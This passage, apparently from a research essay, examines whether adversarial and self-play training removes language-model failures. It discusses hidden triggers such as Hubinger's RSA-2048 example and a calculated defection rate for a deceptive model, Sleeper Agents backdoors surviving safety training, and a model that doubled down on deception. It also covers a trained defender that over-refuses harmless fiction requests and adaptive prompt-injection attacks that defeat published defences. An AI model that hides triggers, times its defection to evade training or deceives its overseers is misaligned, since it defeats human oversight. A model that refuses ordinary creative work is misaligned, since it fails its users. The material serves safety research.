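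A comparison always produces a winner, even between two harmful replies. The defender may then learn to give the less harmful one, and it can learn to deflect only if some pair includes a deflection. If the judge doesn't detect the harm in either reply, it will choose on other grounds, such as style.

Researchers can check for this in mathematics, where the right answers are known. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies self-play on school maths problems with a judge that has no answer key, then uses the key to audit the results. In one set-up, another model solves each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and the two answers are compared. A safety judge cannot rely on such a comparison, because there is rarely a single correct reply.

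Checking the attacker's prompts may be as important as scoring the defender's replies. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that self-play training for reasoning stayed stable under every reward they tried when a strict filter controlled which tasks entered training, and under none of them without the filter. The closest equivalent in a safety game is the check that a rewritten prompt still means what its seed meant. If the result carries over, developers should spend more effort on that check, although making it too strict would also exclude some of the best-disguised attacks.

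## The case that failures the attacker cannot produce stay untrained

The defender learns only from attacks that a person or model has managed to write, however developers arrange the players, rewards and filters. The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger were working on this problem in 2019, three years before DeepMind's experiment with an automated attacker. They were thinking about future systems whose failures could be disastrous, so a low attack success rate would not be good enough.

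Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) builds on Christiano's proposals. It concerns a model that performs well throughout training but still behaves "unacceptably" on some input. The bar for acceptable behaviour is deliberately low, so a model can make an honest mistake or fail to do anything interesting and still meet it. Christiano thought developers could be happy with a model that does well on average and never falls below this bar.

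Rewarding acceptable behaviour in ordinary training gives only a weak guarantee about the model's average behaviour on inputs like those it trained on. Christiano therefore suggested adversarial training, which could in principle remove every failure if the attacker found every input that causes one. But Hubinger points out that some inputs may be very hard to create during training, such as future situations nobody can predict in full detail.

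### A trigger that nobody can write

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two prime numbers, which nobody had found when Hubinger was writing. For a small number like 8,633, finding the factors, 89 and 97, takes some trial and error, and checking them takes one multiplication. Checking the factors of RSA-2048 would also take one multiplication, but no known method can feasibly find them.

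Christiano imagined a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the two factors of RSA-2048. An attacker could know exactly how this model works and still be unable to trigger the bad behavior during training. If someone later publishes the factors, they may appear in the model's input during ordinary use.

Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A model might misbehave only after seeing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The attacker is then even worse off, because nobody knows whether a proof exists, so it can't show that the bad behaviour is possible.

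Another of his examples is a model that behaves differently once the year is 2030. An attacker can trigger a crude version of this behavior just by writing "2030". Triggering it is much harder if the model waits for convincing evidence of the date, such as a digitally signed timestamp. Anyone with the right public key can verify such a timestamp, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.

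Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for reacting to prime factors, but a deceptive model could have a reason to react to them. Hubinger is mainly concerned with such models, which have acquired a goal their developers didn't intend and behave well during training so that training won't change that goal. A deceptive model would look for signs that training was over, and a sign that nobody could fake would be the safest one to wait for. His argument is about hypothetical advanced systems, but a person who tampered with a model's training could also install this kind of trigger on purpose.

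An attacker can also be unable to produce an input because it would take too much work. For example, a training simulation is unlikely to reproduce the history an agent has seen after handling a company's email for six months, even though each message is easy to write.

Christiano proposed relaxing the task so that the attacker only has to describe a dangerous situation, and Hubinger concluded that any meaningful guarantee would probably require looking inside the model. Neither researcher concluded that developers should give up on adversarial training.

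### Could training fix the failure anyway?

Training can still improve a defender's replies to inputs it has never seen. Suppose $L(\theta,x)$ is the defender's loss on input $x$, the attacker sends inputs from a distribution $q$, and $x^*$ is an input it never sends. After one small training step of size $\eta$, the loss on $x^*$ is approximately

$$L(\theta^+,x^*)\approx L(\theta,x^*)-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^*),\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x)\big\rangle$$

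As in La Malfa and colleagues' formula for shared parameters, the outcome depends on the sign of the product in angle brackets. If it is positive, training on the attacks the defender meets also helps with $x^*$. If it is zero, the failure does not change, and if it is negative, the failure gets worse.

The product is probably positive for many jailbreaks, which presumably helps explain why GPT-5.6 resisted many attacks of kinds OpenAI had kept out of its training.

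The model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 is a much harder case. The part that produces the bad behaviour stays inactive in every training exchange, so changing it would barely affect the rewards, and training puts little pressure on it to change. The sceptical argument therefore applies most strongly to failures that depend on a narrow condition and have little in common with anything the attacker can produce. How many real failures are like this is an empirical question.

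### Rare failures and impossible ones

Most attacks that a training game misses are probably possible to write but very unlikely. If each try has a probability $p$ of triggering a certain failure and the tries are independent, the chance that $n$ tries all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

The table applies this to a million training attacks, followed by a billion user queries that trigger the failure at the same rate.

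| Chance of the failure per try | Chance that a million attacks all miss it | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 1 |

So a million attacks would probably miss a failure with odds of 1 in 10 million, which would then happen about 100 times in use. A developer can deal with this by running more attacks. Thirty million would have a 95% chance of finding the failure at least once, and a billion would almost certainly find it.

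The two prime factors of RSA-2048 are probably about 309 digits long, and the odds of guessing either one are below 1 in $10^{300}$. An attacker that made a thousand times as many guesses would still have no realistic chance. The case for scale is that a larger attacker can turn a rare failure into a common one in training, but no realistic amount of computing power will produce these factors by guessing.

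The assumption that attackers and users trigger failures at the same rate is only a simplification. A good attacker concentrates on suspicious inputs, so it may find in an hour a failure that ordinary users would come across once in a decade. But users far outnumber attackers and do things that never occur to an attacker. The failures users trigger may not be independent either, because someone who discovers a jailbreak can post it online, where thousands of people may try it within a day.

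Hubinger approaches the same problem from the other direction, asking how much reassurance a clean record provides. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on all $n$ inputs in training and will face $m$ inputs of the same kind in use. Let $a$ be its unknown chance of behaving acceptably on any one input. If every value of $a$ was equally likely at the outset, the chance of at least one failure in use is

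$$1-\int_0^1 (n+1)\,a^{n}\,a^{m}\,da=\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean training inputs, the formula gives about a 1% chance of a failure in the next 10,000 uses and a 99.9% chance in the next billion. Hubinger acknowledges that the starting assumption is conservative, and developers might reasonably hope for better odds. But the formula is reassuring only if the model is used much less than it was tested, and popular AI products are used an enormous amount.

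The risk is lower if no single failure is disastrous. Under the same assumptions, a 1% risk falls to roughly 0.01% if harm requires two failures, and much further if the two have to happen one after the other.

Hubinger also considers a deceptive model that can't distinguish training from use, so it misbehaves at random, on the chance that training is over. If its goal is to misbehave at least once in use without ever having done so in training, its best strategy succeeds in use with probability $m/(m+n)$, almost the same as before. With a million training inputs ($n$) and a billion uses ($m$), that strategy is to misbehave on about seven inputs per billion. Training would catch the model less than 1% of the time, and the model would almost certainly misbehave at some point in use.

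### Learning before the first success

Those calculations assume the attacker never improves. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning should do better, since every success makes similar attacks more likely, but the first success is difficult to get.

Suppose the attacker writes eight drafts for the same scenario and earns one point for each that works. Training compares each draft's reward with the average of the eight. If two drafts work, the average is 0.25. The successful drafts score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below, and the attacker learns from that difference. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average of zero, so the attacker learns nothing about which draft came closest to working.

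If the attacker finds a rare failure once, it may not become much more likely to find it again, since doubling a probability of 1 in 10 million still leaves it very small. Mode collapse may even move the attacker away from the rare success, towards easier attacks. Replaying the successful attack, as Safety Self-Play does, would help.

Supporters of training games can reply that attackers often get more detailed feedback than a pass or a fail. An attack might work only if it has seven features, each of which the attacker includes by chance one time in ten. All seven would then appear together about once in 10 million drafts. If the judge gives partial credit for each feature, the attacker can find and keep them one at a time. Each feature takes about ten drafts to find, so the attacker needs about 70 drafts.

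Real systems give attackers partial information, such as the token probabilities that GPT-Red often receives and OpenAI's graded rubrics for jailbreaks. With this information, attackers may readily find attacks that they would almost never find by guessing blindly.

However, a graded signal helps only if it improves before the attack succeeds. Two numbers whose product is close to RSA-2048 may affect the model no differently from two random numbers, so even perfect access to the model's token probabilities would not guide the attacker toward the factors. Where the signal does improve gradually, it may lead the attacker to a different, more common weakness, leaving little reason to keep looking for the rare one.

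### The injury classifier

An early attempt to make failures extremely rare used human attackers. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a deliberately simple task used at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which must not introduce any new injury to a character. A second model, a classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury, and a filter rejected any that scored above a strict threshold. An injurious sentence that passed the filter stood in for a catastrophe.

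The story writer had 2.7 billion parameters and the classifier had 304 million, both small even at the time. Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples based on fan fiction, then ran three rounds of attacks, training a new classifier after each.

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand, with the classifier's score on screen. They could submit a story once the score fell below 5%, provided they believed it contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples.
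2. OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' stories, and the researchers discarded any version that the classifier already caught. This added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

To keep the comparison fair, they removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so every classifier trained on the same total.

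| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Misses among 2,447 injurious examples from ordinary stories | 2 | 2 |

Adversarial training made the contractors' work about twice as hard. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. The worst of ten sampled failures from the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final version only implied that someone's father had died. One researcher rated these samples, so the comparison is fairly subjective.

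The tool gave contractors a graded signal, since they could see which word changes brought them closer to success. It cut their search time by about 35 to 40%, a useful gain but much smaller than in the seven-feature example. Human attackers already have a good idea of what might fool a classifier, so they probably gain less from hints than an automated attacker would.

The last row of the table leaves open whether training affected ordinary stories, because it rests on only two misses and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Ziegler and colleagues note that measuring highly reliable systems this way becomes very expensive. They had people label 100,033 ordinary examples to find those two misses. Deliberate attackers don't find every failure, but they are clearly worth having. At ten seconds per example, one person would need about 140 hours of labeling to find one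 miss, while a contractor with the tool could create one in 13 minutes.

Another result bears more directly on the sceptical argument. When Ziegler and colleagues tried the attacks that beat the final classifier on the earlier ones, nearly all worked. Most of the final classifier's weaknesses were therefore probably there from the start, and three rounds of attacks had failed to remove them. People could write examples of all these failures, and they found new ones in under half an hour.

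The contractors' habit of producing borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers, was part of the problem. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more serious failures involving direct injury, partly because they searched differently. The range of attacks therefore depended on who was searching as well as on the tools and time available.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, explains that the team originally wanted a system that never produced an injurious sentence, as far as anyone could tell. The classifier fell well short of that.

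Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model as an attacker and failed, but OpenAI has since built one, GPT-Red. Ziegler's team also expected that larger classifiers would make far fewer mistakes but leave developers in much the same situation. GPT-5.6's results are consistent with that so far, because its failure rates are much lower than its predecessors' but GPT-Red can still find attacks that work.

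### Sleeper agents

In the injury experiment, better attackers could have found the remaining failures. Hubinger and a larger team later studied failures that depend on a hidden trigger by deliberately training language models with backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). A backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger, which may look innocuous, and then pursues a harmful objective.

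The team then tried to remove the harmful behaviour with standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then looked safe in evaluations but kept the harmful behaviour.

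Training against bad behaviour could help to hide it. Suppose, for example, that a model's backdoor is slightly imprecise, so that text resembling the trigger sometimes sets it off.

| Input | Harmful replies before adversarial training | Harmful replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 95% | 95% |
| Text resembling the trigger | 30% | 0% |
| Ordinary text | 0% | 0% |

The attacker doesn't know the real trigger, but it finds some texts that resemble it, and training penalises the model for its replies to them. The model could stop producing harmful replies altogether, or it could become stricter about what counts as the trigger. Either change would earn a perfect score in training, because the attacker never sends the real trigger. The attacker's success rate falls from 30% to zero in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from that number alone which change had happened.

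The *Sleeper Agents* result is a concrete case of the A, B and C example from the discussion of Theorem 1. It suggests that developers can't rely on training on A and B to fix C when the model has learned to treat C as a special case.

One objection is that the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave one way with the trigger and another way without it, which may have made the distinction unusually sharp. A harmful tendency that arose by accident might appear in many situations. An attacker could then find it easily, and training against some cases would be more likely to weaken the rest.

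The objection is a good reason not to treat the experiment as an estimate of how often hidden triggers arise. It weakens the narrower claim less, which is that safety training can fail to remove a trigger the model already has. Researchers need to know the trigger to test that claim, and planting it is the simplest way to be sure. A planted trigger also realistically models sabotage, in which someone deliberately tampers with the training data.

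The evidence is thinner for failures that arise by accident. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* links the sleeper-agent result to tests by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. After acting deceptively, that model sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when asked follow-up questions. This is relevant to the objection because the deception didn't depend on a trigger planted for the experiment. But the model persisted within a conversation, which is little evidence of whether further training could have removed the behaviour.

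An attacker as capable as GPT-Red might do better against a planted trigger than the methods available in January 2024. If text resembling the trigger sometimes works, those partial successes could lead a persistent attacker to the trigger itself. But if the model is first trained against a weaker attacker that finds only the similar text, it may learn to ignore that text, and a stronger attacker would then have no partial successes to follow. Developers who suspect a hidden trigger would therefore do better to search for it with their strongest attacker before training on anything a weaker one has found.

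## Does robustness carry over to attacks of a new kind?

Hidden triggers are an extreme case of the attacks that a training game misses. Most are more ordinary, such as a jailbreak in a style the game's attacker never tried, or an injection in a part of the input it never targeted. Whether the defender resists them depends on what it learned from the attacks it saw.

If the attacker in the out-of-office example always posed as a company administrator during training, the agent might learn to do only what the user's task calls for, which would protect it against almost any injection. Or it might learn to ignore emails from supposed administrators. Both rules would get a perfect score in training, but the second wouldn't protect the agent from an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation that claims no authority.

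Researchers can't read the rule a defender has learned directly from the model, so they infer it from how the defender handles attacks it wasn't trained on. Some published results suggest that robustness carries over to new kinds of attack and others suggest that it doesn't, partly because the tests differ greatly.

### Three kinds of test

Some tests use new attacks from the same attacker that the defender trained against, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's stronger attacks. A good result rules out simple memorisation, but the new attacks may follow the same patterns as those used in training.

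Other tests use an unfamiliar attack family, meaning a method not used in training. Researchers often replay attacks written against a different model, so they are not tuned to the defender under test.

In an adaptive test, the attacker works on the finished defender and changes its approach when an attack fails. Self-RedTeam had its worst results in a test like this, against attacks spread over several turns. An adaptive attack can also belong to a family unfamiliar to the defender.

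### CHASE and five attacks kept out of training

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, set out to discover whether defenders are brittle because they train on too narrow a range of attacks. Their attacker is an open model with 14 billion parameters. It receives no examples of jailbreaks, only an instruction to rewrite a harmful request while keeping its intent, and it learns from the reward

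$$R = S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

Here $S_{\text{bypass}}$ is zero if the defender refuses, and otherwise grows with how specific and convincing the answer is. $I_{\text{intent}}$ measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Because the two are multiplied, the attacker gains little by softening a request until the defender answers it.

The researchers first trained the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, by reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had gotten it to comply. It then refused 48% of those rewrites. Next, they sampled many replies to each rewrite, kept the best refusal, and trained the model to imitate these refusals alongside helpful answers to ordinary requests.

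They tested the result on five methods that neither player had seen. PAIR and AutoDAN also appeared in the Self-RedTeam tests. TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites, PAP uses techniques of persuasion, and the last method translates requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. Each reply received the score

$$(1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate how convincing and specific the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and an answer rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75. The table averages the results over two sets of 100 harmful prompts.

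| Attack | Original model | CHASE, one round | CHASE, three rounds | Trained on PAIR attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Averaged over all five methods, the score fell by 43.2% after one round, 66.1% after two and 76.0% after three.

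The last column shows a defender that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained with the same procedure on attacks collected from PAIR. It became very good at resisting PAIR but hardly any better at resisting the other four methods. They report an overall reduction of 28.6%, but much of that comes from PAIR. On the other four methods, the defender's average score fell by only 9%, while the one-round CHASE defender's fell by 51%.

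The same procedure can produce broad or narrow protection depending on the attacks used in training. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the broader protection to the lack of templates, which they think forced the attacker to discover framings that many jailbreaks share. They may be right, but they compared only two sources of attacks. A defender trained on a mixture of PAIR, TAP and PAP attacks might have done as well on AutoDAN. That would mean the protection came from the variety of attacks and that using templates did no harm.

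Translation attacks became more effective on one of the two prompt sets, with scores rising from 0.04 to about 0.12 for both defenders. The defenders share a training procedure, which probably weakened the model's safety behaviour in other languages. The scores remain low, but this is a small example of training that protects against some attacks while making the model slightly more vulnerable to others.

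PAIR also shows how much adaptation matters. In a standard test, no replayed PAIR attacks got past the one-round defender. When PAIR could revise its prompts against that defender, on requests from the same benchmark, the defender refused only 11% of them. The original Llama model also refused 11%, although the trained defender gave less useful answers. The two tests used different judges, and the original model may also have resisted many of the replayed attacks. Even so, the replayed test alone would give a badly mistaken idea of how the defender handles PAIR.

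### A rule that is too broad

After one round of training, the CHASE defender answered only 44.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Liu and colleagues had measured over 90% for the same Llama model before any such training. The defender answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures, but only 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of those set in a game or similar safe context.

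The model seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound like fiction or role-play. This rule is much broader than a memory of particular prompts, and it carries over to other attack methods because so many jailbreaks put a harmful request inside a story. But nobody wanted the model to learn this rule. A person could apply it without understanding why any of the requests were harmful, and it would make the model nearly useless to a novelist.

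Markasserithodi and colleagues describe the cost as part of the method's strength, since the model refuses exactly the framings that attackers favour. I think this is too generous. A defender that refuses half the harmless questions that look a bit like attacks will also resist many unfamiliar attacks, because those look like attacks too. The defender refused none of 100 everyday requests, but these came from the dataset that had supplied its harmless training examples, so the test was very close to its training data. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. All these measurements describe the defender after one round, and two more rounds may have made it even more cautious.

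Tests against new kinds of attack also need harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. Without them, a defender that has learned only narrow rules but refuses very readily can look like one that has learned a general rule.

### EvoSafety and an unseen method

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSafety, a system that leaves the protected model unchanged. A helper model with 3 billion parameters reads each prompt, looks up the two most similar attacks in a memory, and writes a short prefix. In Steer mode, the system adds this prefix to the start of the prompt to activate the protected model's own safeguards. In Guard mode, it blocks the prompt if the prefix looks likely to produce a refusal.

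During training, the attacker drew on a library of written attack techniques. To test an unfamiliar kind of attack, Zhang and colleagues used Jailbreak-R1, a separate attacker whose techniques weren't in that library. They kept only the attacks that had already beaten the unprotected model, so the success rate without a defence would be 100%.

| Protected model | Techniques seen in training | Jailbreak-R1, unseen |
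|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.8% | 21.7% |

In Steer mode, roughly four out of five unseen attacks stopped working, so most of the protection carried over. On the two Llama models, though, an unseen attack was still about six to eight times as likely to succeed as a familiar one.

Guard mode caught between 98.1% and 99.5% of the same unseen attacks, so the helper can evidently recognise an attack as suspicious more reliably than it can get another model to refuse it. Guard mode also blocked almost no harmless prompts, but these were school maths problems and exam questions, which look nothing like jailbreaks, so the test couldn't have detected the kind of overrefusal that CHASE developed.

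Zhang and colleagues also added recent attacks to the memory without retraining the helper. Guard mode then caught at least 99.9% of the Jailbreak-R1 prompts, which they still describe as unseen. That description is wrong if the additions included attacks from Jailbreak-R1, as the paper's description suggests. Storing new attacks is a sensible defence, but this test measures how quickly the system can be updated, not how well it handles new kinds of attack. In Steer mode, the additions barely helped the largest model, where the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 19.9%.

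Jailbreak-R1 had no chance to adapt its attacks to the helper, because Zhang and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against the model before the helper was added.

### A familiar attacker that still wins half the time

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a defender does worse against the attacker it trained with than against other attackers. The attacker constructs a whole task for an agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text the tools return. Both players start from Qwen3-8B and learn together, and the defender is rewarded for both safety and usefulness.

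The researchers then set attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 100 starting scenarios kept out of training. The final attacker beat the original model 92.6% of the time and the final defender 49.8% of the time, so training had nearly halved the failure rate.

It did much better on four benchmarks from other teams. The table shows attack success rates, except for AgentHarm, which uses a harm score out of 100.

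| Benchmark | Original model | Trained against a frozen attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentHarm | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |

The people who built these benchmarks had never seen this defender, while the training attacker spent the entire run looking for its weaknesses. The attacker also controls more of the scenario than someone who can only plant text in a file. These advantages apparently outweighed the defender's familiarity with its opponent. The 49.8% is therefore not evidence of a failure to generalise, and the benchmark results do not prove that the defender can handle a determined attacker.

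The middle column is evidence that training against a learning attacker helps with attacks from outside the game. When Wang, Wen and colleagues let the attacker learn, without their other change to how tasks are weighted, the attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench was 22.9%, down from 31.0% with a frozen attacker. The frozen attacker also wrote fresh tasks throughout training, so fresh tasks alone don't explain the drop. On AgentDojo, however, even the full system did little better than the one with a frozen attacker.

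### CoDeL and adaptive injections

Prompt injections offer another way to separate general rules from surface patterns, because a researcher can change how the attacker delivers a harmful goal without changing the goal itself. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand. The originals are abrupt commands that demand a harmful action at once. The new versions blend into the user's work and place the harmful step several actions later. Both versions keep the same goal, injection location and tool that the attacker wants to misuse.

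| Defence | How it works | Original attacks that succeed | Rewritten attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 3 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 7 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| TSGuard | Checks each step the agent takes | 4 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

All three defences had relied to some extent on the abruptness of the original commands. TSGuard suffered most.

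CoDeL's attacker is a search program that uses a large language model to write injections. It favours attacks that succeed and that the defender is slow to react to. Over ten rounds against a defender that kept learning, its success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. Yang and colleagues also trained a defender on AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. Those attacks' success rate in training fell much faster, from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds, and eventually reached zero. Yet this defender failed on 9.7% of the attacks in the main AgentDojo test, compared with 4.2% for the defender trained against the search program.

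They then tested CoDeL, without retraining it, on two suites that adapt their injections to the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI. Against Meta-SecAlign, the best of the three rivals, they succeeded 18.9% and 17.5% of the time.

This is encouraging, since the attacker could respond to the defence and still usually failed. But both suites use AgentDojo's tasks, and CoDeL had trained on AgentDojo, so the new injections appeared among familiar inboxes, bank accounts and travel bookings. A third test set, LatentDojo, is closer still to the training attacks. Yang and colleagues count it as a test of generalisation, but they collected its attacks from CoDeL's own search program while it ran against a frozen defender.

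### What a stronger adaptive attacker can do

A low success rate in an adaptive test may only mean that the attacker wasn't very good. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. According to the summary in *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time once the attacker adapted to them.

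The attack success rate reached at least 95% for four defences against prompt injections. Spotlighting marks outside text as untrusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden, to see whether it still takes the same actions. Meta-SecAlign is the only one of the four that trains the model itself.

Meta-SecAlign's results show how much a defense's measured robustness can depend on the attacks used to test it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it failed on 6.8% of AgentDojo's standard attacks with one base model, about 21% of the hand-rewritten ones and 18.9% of AutoDojo's adaptive ones. Under the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, it failed at least 95% of the time. The teams may have used different base models and gave their attackers different numbers of attempts, so these figures aren't directly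 comparable. But they make CoDeL's 8.1% hard to rely on, because it comes from the same AutoDojo suite on which Meta-SecAlign looked fairly safe.

Training against injections can still help. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers, including their own AutoPI, against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model trained against injections. AutoPI was the most successful, but it broke only 6 of 97 scenarios, and a single fixed injection broke 4. Adaptation added very little, even though the attackers knew the user's task and the goal of the attack and could try many times.

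Haiku 5.5 is much newer and more capable than the models in most academic defences, and Anthropic has far more resources for training it. The result fits the case for scale better than the idea that any defence will collapse under enough effort. But 6% does not establish an upper limit, because these attackers only rewrote injected text. A stronger attacker might break Haiku 5.5's defences, as Nasr and colleagues broke the earlier ones.

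### When more attacks make things worse

Training on extra attacks can also leave a defender weaker. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, Lipeng He and colleagues (2026) added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to a defender's training. The attacks clustered around two templates. Damianakis and Psounis report that the success rate of an unseen attack family then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Some of that five-point rise could be chance, but the extra training did not provide general protection.

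Anthropic found a similar problem while developing Claude Opus 5.5. According to its report, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned to identify injections by their source. If every attack in training arrives through a tool, the model can do well by distrusting tool results and trusting the user's message, but that rule fails when the user pastes in an email that contains an injection.

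This looks like an example of the problem described in the previous section, where training on familiar attacks makes an unfamiliar failure worse. CHASE's translation results may be another example. Such side effects are easy to miss because every metric in the training game is improving.

Damianakis and Psounis also cite two findings about jailbreaks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) reported that adversarial training protected least against attacks unlike those used in training. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026) found that covering more attack skills improved resistance to unseen jailbreaks even when the amount of training data stayed the same. The second result is especially useful because larger training sets are usually more varied too, which makes it hard to tell whether quantity or variety improved resistance.

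Lipeng He and colleagues tried to teach the broad rule directly. Their system, RETA, trains the defender to reason about whether an action serves the user's task before taking it, rather than to look for signs of an injection. Adding this reasoning to ordinary adversarial fine-tuning cut the success rate of held-out fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. Against an adaptive attack using genetic search, the rate fell from 40.0% to 27.5%.

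The improvement on fixed attacks is about as large as one would hope to see if the defender had learned a general rule. But the defender still loses more than a quarter of the time to an attacker that can search. Perhaps it learned what to check for but can still be misled when it checks, for example by text that makes a harmful action look like a normal part of the task. RETA also trains on attacks chosen to cover many ways of disguising an injection, which should help with this problem.

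### Good on average, weak in one place

Most of these findings are compatible if we distinguish a defender's average performance from its weakest point. Suppose there are ten families of attack, and a defender fails 2% of the time against each of nine and 60% of the time against the tenth. A test with equal numbers from each family gives a failure rate of 7.8%, and the defender's robustness does mostly carry over. But an adaptive attacker that discovers the tenth family will use only that family and succeed 60% of the time.

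Damianakis and Psounis put the same point more formally. Let $R_c(f)$ be the share of scenarios in which a model $f$ holds out against the best attacker limited to class $c$ of techniques. If a test covers only the classes in $S$, out of all classes $\mathcal{C}$, then

$$\min_{c\in S}R_c(f)\;\ge\;\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}R_c(f)$$

The model's true weakest point is at least as weak as the one the test finds, and it may be much weaker. Adding more attacks from the same classes won't close the gap.

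Even an adaptive attacker can overlook the best technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. When the testers limited the attacker to injections that imitate a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. So in at least 24% of all scenarios, the narrow attacker succeeded and the general one failed. The general attacker could use these injections too, but it tried them too few times.

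AutoPI is designed to prevent this by working through a catalogue of 34 techniques, divided into 132 narrower versions. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for each version and then revises the ones that fail. Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with repeated refinement of one strong injection, giving each method 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B.

| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked at least once |
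|---|---|---|
| Refine one strong injection | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Sweep the catalogue, then refine | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The attacker with the higher success rate found fewer of the model's weaknesses. This matters because training games usually reward attackers only for success. A developer who chose between these two attackers by success rate alone would train the defender against fewer of its weaknesses.

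Damianakis and Psounis haven't trained a defender on the wider set of attacks, so we don't yet know whether doing so would make it safer. They propose training defenders on equal numbers of attacks from AutoPI and its rivals, then comparing them on held-out adaptive attacks. Even if the result is favourable, the catalogue contains only known techniques, so a thorough search of it can still miss a weakness that nobody has noticed.

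## Does strong self-play leave gaps? The evidence from Go

When a safety-trained language model still fails, researchers often can't tell why. The attacker may have missed the weakness in training, the judge may have scored the model's responses wrongly, or the model may not be capable enough. The board game Go largely rules out the last two explanations. Its exact rules let a program score a finished game without error, and the best Go programs are much stronger than the best human players. Yet between 2022 and 2024, researchers repeatedly beat these programs with strategies that would lose to an amateur.

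In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo learns from its own games

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, a program that learns entirely by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, KataGo uses the network to explore likely continuations. Researchers measure the size of this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

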